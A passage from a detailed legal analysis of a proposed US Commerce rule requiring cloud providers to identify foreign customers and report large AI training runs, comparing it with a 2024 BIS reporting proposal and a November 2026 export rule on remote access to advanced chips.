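Suppose a company owns 40 percent of the lab and a foreign individual owns half of that company. Multiplying the two shares gives her 20 percent of the lab, which is below the threshold. But if she controls the company, she also controls its whole 40 percent stake. She may well control it if many small shareholders own the other half, but if one other person owns that half, neither of them can direct the company alone.

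Commerce did not say whether to assess indirect ownership by multiplying stakes or by tracing control. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought that "owns or controls" would cover at least one indirect tier, meaning the people who control an entity with a 25 percent stake. That is the more natural reading, so multiplying stakes alone could miss people the rule covers.

| Foreign individual's position | Share by multiplication | Share under the individual's control | Beneficial owner by ownership or control of shares? |
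|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 27% of the lab directly | 27% | 27% | Yes |
| Invests in a fund with 200 equal investors that owns 40% | 0.2% | None | No |
| Alone decides how that fund votes | None, unless she also invests | 40% | Probably |
| Owns 50% of a company that owns 40% | 20% | 40% or none, depending on the other owners | Unclear |
| Owns 60% of a company that owns 40% | 24% | 40%, if a majority controls the company | Probably |
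| Owns 50% of a company that owns 40%, and 6% directly | 26% | 46% or 6% | Probably |

There is good reason to count indirect holdings in some form. If only direct holdings mattered, a foreign lab could set up a wholly owned American subsidiary to sign the contract. The subsidiary's only shareholder would be a company, so no individual would meet the ownership test. Commerce is very unlikely to have meant to make the rule so easy to avoid. On the form for its AI training report, Commerce also asks for the "ultimate beneficial owner", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of chains of ownership.

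The proposed rule also doesn't define "ownership interests." An investor might be entitled to 30 percent of a lab's profits but have no votes, or might hold a loan that converts into shares later. A provider can't calculate an ownership percentage until it knows which of these interests to count.

### What "substantial control" might mean

Commerce did not define "substantial control" either, and asked the public what it should mean. The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had used the same two-part test in a proposal on company ownership. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* defined both "substantial control" and "ownership interest". A provider could reasonably use those definitions while Commerce has none, but they would not bind Commerce.

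The meaning of "substantial control" matters most for labs where voting power doesn't match share ownership. A founder with 10 percent of the shares and 60 percent of the votes would have substantial control on almost any reading. A nonprofit lab may have no owners, so control would be the only test. A chief executive with no shares is a less certain case. If such a person qualifies, a Delaware lab whose British chief executive lives in London would have a foreign beneficial owner even if every shareholder were American.

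A careful provider would ask the lab for its list of shareholders, the rights of each class of shares, and the names of the people who can appoint the board or direct its decisions. It could then require a senior officer to certify the answers. The coalition complained that Commerce had not assured providers that they could rely on such answers without investigating further. Some further checking is reasonable when a lab is spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

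### When the owners change

An AI lab may raise money several times during a five-year cluster contract. If a foreign individual acquires 30 percent of the lab in the third year, it is unclear whether the exclusion ends.

The preamble's exception for added foreign beneficial owners suggests that the rule still applies to an Account after it opens. But the regulatory text refers to what the provider determines about a "potential customer", which suggests a single check before the Account opens. If the rule no longer applies to the Account after that check, a provider could argue that the rule's requirements for updates don't apply either.

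The better reading is that the provider must keep checking, because each program has to include procedures that require customers to report new beneficial owners and procedures for periodically verifying the information customers have given. A cluster contract could meet this need by requiring the lab to give notice before any investment that brings an individual's stake to 25 percent. The notice clause should also cover existing owners who move. A French citizen with a 30 percent stake who moves from San Francisco to Paris may stop being a US person even though her stake hasn't changed.

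Even then, the lab is still an American customer, so the provider would be collecting data on a foreign beneficial owner, and only part of the full data list makes sense for her. The provider can easily get her name and address, but an investor who never uses the cluster has no login records to collect.

### Foreign labs, foreign subsidiaries and shared capacity

The simplest case of a foreign customer would be a French lab that reserves 16,000 chips for three years at an American provider's data center in Ohio. This hypothetical resembles Commerce's first example for the training report, in which a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's infrastructure.

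Before opening the Account, the provider would collect the full set of data, including the country under whose laws the lab exists and the places from which it will use the cluster. It would then verify the lab and its beneficial owners through documents, other methods or both. The provider's program must state when it would refuse an Account, restrict its use or close it if verification fails. Because the cluster has 16,000 chips, the provider should finish these checks before ordering any equipment for the lab.

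If an American lab's Irish subsidiary signs the contract for a cluster, the customer is an Irish company, and the identification duties apply even if every owner is American. If the lab signs in its own name through a Dublin branch, the customer is still American. The group can therefore avoid the extra work by having the American parent sign. If the parent then passes computing capacity to the Irish subsidiary, the provider has to consider whether this counts as resale to a foreign person.

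Suppose instead that the French lab sets up a Delaware company with an office in San Francisco, and that company signs the contract. The customer is now a US person, but if one founder in Paris owns 35 percent of the French parent, she indirectly owns 35 percent of the customer, so the exclusion should not apply. If no individual owns or controls 25 percent or more, the result depends on whether someone in Paris has substantial control over the customer. A chief executive who sets its budget and can replace its directors probably does.

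The French lab might instead sign in its own name, give its San Francisco office as its address, and claim to be a "person located in the United States". That phrase is unclear, which also affects foreign cloud companies with American data centers. A provider would take a considerable risk by accepting this claim, and would save only a modest amount of paperwork.

Suppose an American customer rents 8,000 chips and lets a Korean startup run its own software on 3,000 of them. Like any lab that lets out capacity, the customer would have to identify the startup, but it is less clear whether the original provider must identify the startup too. If the customer planned to share the chips from the start, it did not open the Account solely for its own use, so the provider would have trouble relying on the version of the exclusion that contains the words "opened for use by that U.S. person". If the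 customer decided to share them a year later, the provider has a better argument that the exclusion applies, though under the preamble resale would still end it.

An American lab does not become a foreign customer when its own engineers log in from Zurich, because the customer is the company that signed the contract.

### Exemptions under section 7.306

Under section 7.306, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider, a type of Account or lessee, or a particular foreign reseller from the identification duties. The exemption would not cover the training report or the enforcement provisions.

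To obtain one, a provider would show that it follows security best practices through an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", a written program for detecting and responding to signs of hacking ("Red Flags"). The provider's board or a senior manager would have to approve and oversee the program. The Secretary would consider how well the program detects abuse, how closely the provider supervises its resellers, and whether the provider cooperates with law enforcement and takes part in joint industry work. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

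The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought this program would probably be more burdensome than customer identification. One category of Red Flag is suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can detect only if it already collects identity evidence. The coalition also objected that Commerce had set no deadline for decisions and could revoke an exemption at any time.

These objections are particularly strong for a provider with one customer. If that customer is wholly American, the rule already excludes the Account. If it is foreign, the provider would have to build a security program and report on it every year to avoid identifying a single company. The exemption makes more sense for a large cloud company that already monitors thousands of Accounts for abuse.

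An exemption for a type of Account could be more useful. For example, Commerce might exempt clusters reserved for one company under a contract of at least three years, since hackers looking for disposable servers are unlikely to rent them. The Secretary would still need to make a finding on security practices. In addition, the detailed application procedure covers only providers and their foreign resellers, although the preamble also describes applications for types of Account and lessee.

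### The cost for a provider with one customer

Commerce estimated the cost of each task from the hours it would take, valuing a manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157.

| Task | Time assumed | Cost to one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 2 manager hours and 10 lawyer hours | $1,806 once |
| Developing a program | 80 manager hours | $9,440 once |
| Identifying and verifying a customer | About 20 manager minutes | About $39 per new Account |
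| Updating the program | 20 to 80 manager hours and 16 to 24 lawyer hours per update | $4,872 to $39,624 a year, for one to three updates |
| Certifying the program | 8 to 24 manager hours and 5 lawyer hours | $1,729 to $3,617 a year |

On these figures, a provider with one customer would spend about $11,285 on learning the rule, developing a program and identifying the customer. Updates and certifications would add at least $6,601 a year. With an update and a certification every year, the total over a five-year contract would be between about $44,000 and $227,000. The higher figure is about 0.02 percent of a $1 billion contract.

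Commerce assumed 100 to 1,000 new Accounts a year, for which identification would cost between $3,894 and $38,940, or about $39 per Account. A provider with one customer would pay for only one check, but the 20 minutes Commerce assumed is far too little time to trace the owners of an AI lab. If the check took 20 manager hours and 40 lawyer hours, it would cost $8,640 at Commerce's rates, more than 200 times the $39 estimate.

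The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and $1 million to set up an identification program. Most of that engineering would go into automated sign-up systems, which a provider with one negotiated contract doesn't need. The review time matters more to such a provider, because tracing the lab's owners could delay the signing of the contract by 210 days if it took as long as the slowest bank reviews.

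## The separate duty to report AI training by foreign persons

Under section 7.308 of the proposed rule, a U.S. IaaS provider that rents a large cluster to a foreign lab would probably have to report the lab's biggest training runs to Commerce. It is much less clear whether an American lab would have to report using its own cluster to train a model for a foreign partner. Commerce also left out the technical threshold for deciding which models count.

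A provider exempt from customer identification would no longer file the annual certification, which describes how it detects large training runs, but it would still have to report those runs.

### Who reports, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security would require each U.S. IaaS provider to file a report whenever it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Covered transactions include any that "could result" in a foreign person training a large AI model of concern or having one trained for it. The foreign person's nationality makes no difference, so a British lab's training run would count as much as a Chinese lab's. Several trade associations asked Commerce to consider limiting the reporting requirement to countries of concern (CCIA, *IaaS Multi Association Letter*, 2024).

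Commerce took the meaning of "knowledge" from its export control regulations, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Commerce could infer that awareness from a provider's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, so a provider couldn't protect itself by not asking a foreign lab why it wanted 100,000 chips. As Steptoe pointed out, it is enough that someone could use the model maliciously, even if the provider doesn't suspect the customer of anything.

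Read literally, the words "could result" broaden the duty further, requiring a report as soon as a provider knows that a contract makes a large training run possible, even if nobody has planned one. SIIA objected that almost any purchase of computing could lead to a large model at some point, and asked Commerce to cover only usage that does result in one. Commerce's examples suggest a narrower meaning, because each involves a particular model or a customer's intention to train one. The report must also include start and completion dates, which a provider couldn't supply if it knew of no planned run. The narrower meaning is more workable, but it would be risky for a provider to rely on it because the wording is broader.

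The deadline is 15 calendar days from the transaction or from the provider's knowledge of it. Commerce did not say which date applies if they differ. The date of knowledge makes more sense, since the provider has no duty to report until it knows. Even so, if a foreign lab describes its planned model while negotiating for a new campus, the provider would have to report within 15 days of signing, perhaps a year before the first server is running. Providers would report "estimated" operations and "anticipated" dates, which allows for such early reports.

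Reports involving a foreign reseller take longer. The reseller would have 15 days after learning of a training run to report it to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines conflict if the reseller learns of the run late. If it finds out 40 days after the transaction, it has until day 55 to tell its supplier, whose own deadline passed on day 30. Commerce presumably didn't mean to penalize the supplier for this, but the text contains no exception.

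A supplier that found evidence of a reseller failing to report would first have to ask the reseller for proof of compliance. If the failure continued, the supplier would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. A lab renting a whole cluster through that reseller would then lose access, even if the lab had given the reseller all the information it needed.

### Why "transaction" is wider than "Account"

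The duty to report training depends on a transaction rather than on an Account, as the identification duties do. Commerce defined a transaction as "any transfer of value", whether proposed or completed, including purchases of goods and services, investments, mergers and acquisitions.

In Example 1, a foreign company signs an ordinary contract to train a model on a U.S. IaaS provider's infrastructure. The model's specifications meet the technical conditions, so the transaction is covered.

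In Example 2, a US company buys shares in a foreign company and pays for part of them with credits for its own computing infrastructure. The US company has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large AI model of concern. The investment is the covered transaction, so the reporting deadline could pass before the foreign company opens an Account. The size of the deal could also affect the penalty. If a cloud company invested $2 billion in a foreign lab, including $500 million in credits, and Commerce treated the whole investment as the transaction, the maximum civil penalty for not reporting it would be $4 billion.

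In Example 3, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, and the specifications at first fall short of the technical conditions. After training begins, changes to the procedure or new insights into the model's capabilities give the US company reason to believe that the model will meet them. The transaction becomes reportable at that point, and the deadline would run from then, not from the later date when the model reaches the threshold. If the company decided on day 150 to extend a run, knowing that the model would cross the threshold on day 289, its report would be due by day 165.

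Because "transaction" is so broad, the reporting duty could also apply to companies that supply no computing to the lab. For example, an American company might run a cloud service in Ohio and lease an empty data hall in Texas to a French lab that brings its own chips. The lease creates no Account, but the Ohio business makes the company a U.S. IaaS provider, and the lease is a transfer of value that could result in training. Read literally, the rule would require the company to report. Example 4 is a good reason to doubt this result, because Commerce gave the building's owner no duty there.

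Section 7.308 doesn't require the provider to be a party to the transaction. Taken literally, it would require a cloud company that read about a competitor's contract with a foreign lab to report it. The preamble more sensibly describes a provider that knows it "will engage or have engaged" in the transaction, and Commerce almost certainly intended that limit.

### Companies that train models but don't sell computing

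The duty applies to a "U.S. IaaS provider", but only Example 1 uses that term for one of the companies. In Examples 3 and 4, a "U.S. person" trains a model for a foreign company. Training a model for a customer does not by itself make a company an IaaS provider.

Examples 2 and 3 can be reconciled with the duty because, in each, Commerce concluded only that the transaction is covered and did not say who must report it. On this reading, the US company in Example 3 would report only if it also sold computing to someone. Example 4 is harder to explain this way, because Commerce made the US company responsible for the report without calling it a provider.

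The better reading is that the duty applies only to U.S. IaaS providers. If the examples extended it to every US person, the words "U.S. IaaS provider" would be almost pointless. The duty would also go further than Order 14110, which Commerce was carrying out and which, according to the preamble, called for a report when a foreign person transacts "with that United States IaaS provider" to train a model. However, Example 4 would count against a company that relied on this reading.

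This reading has an odd consequence for AI labs. A lab that only trains models would have no duty to report its work for foreign partners. But if it rented 500 spare chips to a startup, it would become a U.S. IaaS provider and might have to report all its work for foreign partners, including runs unrelated to the startup.

### An American lab that trains a model for a foreign partner

Suppose an American lab with only American owners rents 40,000 chips from an American cloud company. The lab agrees to train a large model for a Japanese carmaker, using the lab's own engineers and software. The training is plainly for a foreign person, but the cloud company's customer is the American lab, and the rule doesn't cover accounts of wholly American customers.

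The case against reporting rests on the wording of that exclusion. Under section 7.302, "this subpart will not apply" to an Account opened for use by a verified US person, and section 7.308 is part of the same subpart. The exemption provision in section 7.306 expressly leaves section 7.308 in force, but the exclusion for US persons does not. This suggests that Commerce would have preserved the training report in the exclusion if it had wanted to.

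One argument for requiring a report is that the exclusion applies to Accounts, while the reporting duty applies to transactions. Commerce covered transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, which suggests that the foreign person need not deal with the provider directly. Examples 3 and 4 both involve an American company training a model for a foreign one. If the exclusion overrode the reporting duty, a foreign lab could avoid the report by hiring an American company to rent the cluster and run the training.

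Even with the exclusion, the words "for, or on behalf of" would still apply when one foreign company acts for another. For the cloud company, the exclusion is probably the better reading, because "this subpart" is hard to read as "this subpart except section 7.308".

The exclusion doesn't help the lab itself, because its contract with the carmaker is a transaction but not an Account. The lab would have to report if it were a U.S. IaaS provider, which depends on whether it sells computing to anyone. The same is true if the lab owns the cluster.

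If the lab sells no computing, probably nobody would have to report a large training run for a foreign company on American machines. Commerce probably did not intend this, and could prevent it by adding "except section 7.308" to the exclusion. Until then, a cautious cloud company could require its American customers to disclose any large training run they do for a foreign partner.

It is also unclear whether having a foreign shareholder is enough to trigger the reporting duty. If a person living abroad owns 30 percent of the American lab, the exclusion no longer applies, but the lab is still a US person training its own model. It would be implausible to say that the lab trains the model "for" her. Yet Commerce asks for the name of the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer" in the report, which suggests that a foreign owner might be enough. Commerce should clarify this,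 because many American labs may have such a shareholder.

### The missing threshold

Under the proposed rule, a large AI model of concern must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern", and it must also be able to aid or automate some part of a cyberattack. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious security risk. Commerce planned to set the exact technical conditions in later interpretive rules.

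Commerce had not issued those rules by 29 April 2024, when the Center for Democracy & Technology filed its comment (CDT 2024). Whether it issued any afterwards is unconfirmed. Trump's revocation of Order 14110 removed the instruction to set the conditions, which makes later action less likely.

Without the conditions, a provider could argue that no model qualifies yet. Commerce could reply that the general definition applies on its own, but that definition is very broad. It lists social engineering and disinformation among the harmful uses, so CDT argued that it could include almost any model that generates text or images. BSA called "technical parameters of concern" imprecise and asked Commerce to use a fixed amount of computing instead.

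BSA suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, the interim figure in Order 14110. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. The figure no longer applies, but it is still useful for judging which clusters a similar threshold would affect.

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip contributes 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

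| Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 289 days |
| 16,000 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 181 days |
| 32,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 days |

A French lab that reserved 16,000 chips for three years could therefore complete about six runs of 10^26 operations, one after another. A lab with 1,000 chips for three years couldn't complete one, even if the chips ran at full theoretical speed. Chips twice as fast would halve all the times in the table.

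BSA acknowledged that a computing threshold is imperfect. The threshold would miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities, and it could include customers who use large clusters for something other than training. A lab could also split one training run between two providers, each of which would see only part of the computing used.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is another difficulty. SIIA asked Commerce to exclude it because the proposed definition of training covers any process by which a model learns from data. In the preamble, Commerce suggested that the threshold might depend on the computing used to "pre-train" a model, meaning its initial, general training. Suppose a foreign company takes a model that someone else pre-trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22. By that measure, the model would already be over the 10^26 threshold. If Commerce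 counted only the operations in the new run, the company would be at one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

### What the provider of a single-customer cluster would know

SIIA told Commerce that providers can normally see only how much computing a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. A provider with one customer would know somewhat more, because it negotiated the contract and perhaps designed the cluster around the customer's needs. It would still need the customer's help to complete the report.

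| Information in the report | What the provider would know from the contract and the cluster alone |
|---|---|
| Name, address, contact and payment details | Nearly all of it |
| Ultimate beneficial owner | Only what the lab has disclosed |
| IP addresses, with the time of each access | Only if the provider runs or monitors the login system |
| Model of the main AI chips | Yes |
| Estimated number of operations | An upper limit, from the number of chips and the length of the contract |
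| Start and completion dates of the run | Only the dates when the chips are available |
| How the lab protects its model weights | Little or nothing |
| Serious security incidents in the last four years | Only those involving the provider's own systems |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The incidents in the last row include unauthorized access to a model's weights or source code.

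The upper limit on operations can overstate how much training a customer does. The owner of a 100,000-chip cluster can work out that its customer could pass 10^26 operations in about a month, but it can't tell from the chips alone whether the customer will train a new model or run a finished one for users. Even a customer that does train may use the cluster for many small experiments. A provider that also manages the software that assigns jobs to servers may see how long each job runs and on how many chips, but a bare-metal provider may see neither.

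Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That might be enough time to copy the customer's details, but not to obtain information about four years of security incidents from a lab that considers it confidential. The provider would also have to certify that the report is "true, correct, and complete", although much of its content would be the lab's own account.

A provider could require the customer by contract to supply this information, which is easier with one customer than with thousands. SIIA expected that providers would have to renegotiate existing contracts and thought many foreign customers would refuse to disclose their training practices. A lab that accounts for most of a provider's revenue would be in a strong position to refuse. BSA proposed that foreign customers report directly to the government, with the provider checking only that they had done so.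 This is better for single-customer clusters because the lab has the information and the provider mostly doesn't, though it would be harder to enforce against a lab with no presence in the United States.

### The objection under the Stored Communications Act

Even if a provider had all the information, the Stored Communications Act might prohibit it from sending the report. This 1986 privacy statute restricts what a "remote computing service" can disclose about its customers to the government. The term means a company that provides computer storage or processing to the public over an electronic communications system. CDT argued that most IaaS providers fit this description.

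Under the Act, the government needs a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address and payment details from such a company, and may need a court order for records of IP addresses. Commerce would require providers to hand over the same information routinely, without a subpoena or court order. CDT concluded that Commerce's emergency powers under IEEPA couldn't override the Act, because a general power does not displace a specific and detailed prohibition. The Act's emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which selling computing to a foreign lab does not involve.

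BSA extended the argument to the details of the training run, saying the government would need a warrant if those details reveal the content of a customer's communications and a court order if they don't. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on privacy and free expression, commented that the report "directly conflicts" with the Act. CCIA and other associations were more cautious, asking Commerce in a joint letter to clarify whether and how the report and the Act interact.

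The objection is strong for a large public cloud company, but a single-customer contract might avoid it because the Act allows disclosure with consent. CDT said this exception doesn't apply, and it is right about the proposal as written, since Commerce would require the report whether or not the customer agreed. But a provider could make consent a term of its contract with a foreign lab, which would have lawyers and know exactly what it was agreeing to disclose. A court might still question whether the lab's consent was genuine if no American provider would supply it without that term.

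The Act may not apply to a company that sells computing only to one or two labs, because it arguably doesn't provide computing "to the public". The proposed rule's definition of an IaaS product has no such limit, so the company could be an IaaS provider without being a remote computing service. Amazon or Oracle would find this argument much harder to make, since both sell computing to the public. CDT asked Commerce to drop the reporting duty or limit it to companies outside the Act. If Commerce chose the second option, firms that build clusters for a single lab could be among the few that still had to report.

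## How other US rules would treat the same clusters

The Commerce Department has written two other rules that cover large AI clusters whether or not anyone supplies an IaaS product. A September 2024 proposal would have required American companies that held very large clusters to report them. An export control rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a license when advanced chips outside the United States give a Chinese company more than a fixed amount of computing power. Both are clearer than the proposed customer identification rule about chips that a lab owns or leases, but Commerce would not learn from either one who is renting servers in Texas.

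### The September 2024 proposal and lab-owned clusters

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to collect quarterly notices from companies that build large AI models or hold large clusters (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the Bureau's rules on industrial surveys. A "covered U.S. person" would have notified BIS of any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The notices would also have covered any such activity planned for the next six months.

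An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a cluster would need roughly 101,000 of them to exceed 10^20 operations per second. The chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations, so about 50,500 would be enough on that count. BIS did not say which count to use. A lab with 70,000 H100s would have a cluster to report only if 8-bit operations were counted.

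For a lab that owns its chips, possession is a much easier test to apply than "provides". A lab acquires a cluster of 150,000 H100s whether it builds the cluster itself or buys the chips and pays a hosting firm to run them. It would not matter who replaced failed parts or whether the hosting firm supplied its own storage. If Anthropic owned that many chips at one of its Fluidstack sites, it would have to report them.

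With rented clusters, more than one company might have to report. At Abilene, Oracle acquired the servers, so it would report the cluster, while OpenAI would report its largest training runs. In a finance lease, the lessor acquires the chips and the lab comes into possession of them, so both might send a notice. Duplicate reports would add little work, since BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and expected all the new reports together to take 5,000 hours a year.

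The wording covers existing clusters less clearly. Biden's Order 14110 covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, but BIS listed only the events of acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. A company that finished its cluster before the rule took effect could argue that it had nothing to report. BIS probably did not intend to exempt such companies, because it wrote in the preamble that companies that "have developed" such clusters would have to submit information.

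Reporting under the BIS proposal does not depend on the customer's nationality. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about American industry's ability to support national defense. A lab with only American owners would therefore report on the same terms as any other American company. A foreign lab renting in the United States could go entirely unreported. The French lab with 16,000 chips in Ohio is not a covered U.S. person, and its provider's cluster would reach only about 16 percent of the threshold if the chips were H100s. Yet the lab could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six months.

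For this proposal, BIS also limited the phrase "located in the United States" to individuals. The Dutch cloud company with a data center in New Jersey would therefore be outside the rule, however many chips it owned there, unless it held them through an American subsidiary.

In November 2024 AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not finalized. Two months later Trump revoked Order 14110, removing the instruction to collect the reports. BIS can still conduct surveys under the Defense Production Act, and it sent AI companies a mandatory one in January 2024. It is unconfirmed whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal.

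### What the November 2026 rule restricts

American export controls already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, including their operations in other countries. But those companies could still rent capacity on such chips in data centers outside China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule against this, titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect when it was published four days later. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while BIS is still taking comments.

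The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips or servers if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million in "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing speed. The access must be "to or for" companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the proposed training report.

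WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the license requirement continues after the hardware is sold and applies to anyone who possesses it or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. If a data center in Norway first serves a Norwegian bank and then uses the same chips to serve a Chinese lab, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips have not moved. Data centers that already provide "significant" computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

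Under this wording, most of the questions about IaaS don't matter, because the license requirement would be the same whether a Chinese lab rented bare-metal servers or bought a fully managed service. If the lab instead buys the chips and houses them abroad, a 2023 control applies to exports to companies headquartered in China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this control still covers recipients in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to the National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese lab would therefore gain little by buying chips instead of renting them.

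### How many chips make 12 million

Total processing performance (TPP) is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The National Law Review gives the exact figure as 15,832. At that figure, 757 H100s have a combined TPP of 11,984,824, and 758 exceed 12 million.

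Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the White House had equated an earlier limit of 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, nearly the same as the first source's value.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
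| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

TPP accounts for bit length, so it avoids the ambiguity in the September 2024 proposal. An H100 does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP is the same at both.

The threshold is very low for AI training. On the assumptions used earlier for the training report, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The September 2024 cluster threshold was about 130 times as high, counting 16-bit operations. TPP measures speed rather than the amount of work done, so 1,000 chips have the same TPP whether they are reserved for a weekend or for five years.

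Spreading chips over several linked sites doesn't keep a customer below the threshold, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that digital links are enough for sites to count as linked. If a Chinese company has 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP and the two together about 12.7 million. Running them as one system would bring them within section 744.24.

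It is less clear whether chips used by unrelated Chinese customers are counted together. The National Law Review describes access given to covered "companies", whereas Katten refers to "a" company. Two customers with 400 H100s each at the same site would exceed the limit only if their chips are counted together. This question does not arise for a cluster reserved for one customer.

### A cluster with one Chinese user

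An older provision can apply to single-customer clusters well below 12 million TPP. BIS now says section 744.23 already required a license where a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than half of the total computing power. A Chinese company that reserves an entire data center with 200 H100s is its exclusive user, even though it uses only about 3.2 million TPP.

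The new section matters more when the reserved cluster is part of a larger site. If a Chinese company reserves 1,000 of a data center's 20,000 H100s, it uses only 5 percent of the total, but those 1,000 chips' combined 15.8 million TPP is still enough to require a license under section 744.24.

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the company that signs the contract. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license is also needed when a customer uses the computing to train or supply models for restricted companies. In the earlier example of an American lab training a model for a Japanese carmaker, moving the cluster to Norway would not create a license requirement, because Japan is not on the list. If the carmaker were Chinese and the lab used 1,000 H100s, the supplier and operator of the chips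 would need to consider whether a license was required. The proposed rule, by contrast, probably excludes the cloud company's Account with a wholly American lab, even when the lab trains a model for someone else.

A customer's chip use is harder to measure when the provider supplies a finished model. A lab might use 50,000 H100s in Norway to answer queries from thousands of businesses. If a Chinese company's queries occupied 2 percent of the chips on average, its share would be 1,000 chips, which exceeds the threshold, but a 1 percent share would be 500 chips, which does not. BIS could count only that share or every chip that runs the model. A lab selling to large Chinese customers would want to know which method applies before choosing where to run the service.

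The ownership test also differs from the proposed rule's. Suppose a person living in Shanghai owns 30 percent of an American lab. Under the proposed rule, she is a foreign beneficial owner and the lab's Account loses its exclusion. Under the November 2026 rule, her stake alone would not normally create a license requirement, because the lab has its headquarters in America and no Chinese parent. Jones Day describes restricted customers more broadly, including companies that individuals in the listed countries own or control, so a careful supplier would still investigate.

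### Customer checks without a general duty to identify customers

Chip suppliers now have to look closely at the customers of foreign data centers. To show that it lacks knowledge of a prohibited use, a supplier should obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether restricted persons own or control any of them. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before proceeding.

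BIS had already used customer checks in its chip licensing. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how it reviews certain chip exports. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a vendor's article on the change, lists strict customer checks among the conditions for sales to China.

These checks will probably lead many foreign data centers to identify their customers, but the November 2026 rule is an export control on hardware. It does not require cloud companies to identify every foreign customer or to report training runs. The rule affects a French or British lab only if the lab is connected to a restricted company.

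Section 744.24 also does not apply to chips installed in the United States. The National Law Review points out that these chips have not been exported and that BIS consistently refers to foreign data centers. The proposed customer identification rule would therefore still be useful when a Chinese lab rents chips in Ohio from an American company.

### ByteDance's computing in Malaysia

Chinese companies have used both foreign-owned and American-owned capacity abroad. In a January 2025 interview in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years. He attributed much of it directly to Chinese companies, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance. American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle owned some of it, which he thought was probably for ByteDance and other clients.

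Patel's account is an analyst's estimate and does not describe the contract for any one cluster. This comparison therefore uses a hypothetical case in which ByteDance has sole use of 10,000 H100s in one Malaysian building. The chips' combined TPP is about 158 million, more than 13 times the new threshold, but the cluster reaches only about a tenth of the cluster threshold in the September 2024 proposal.

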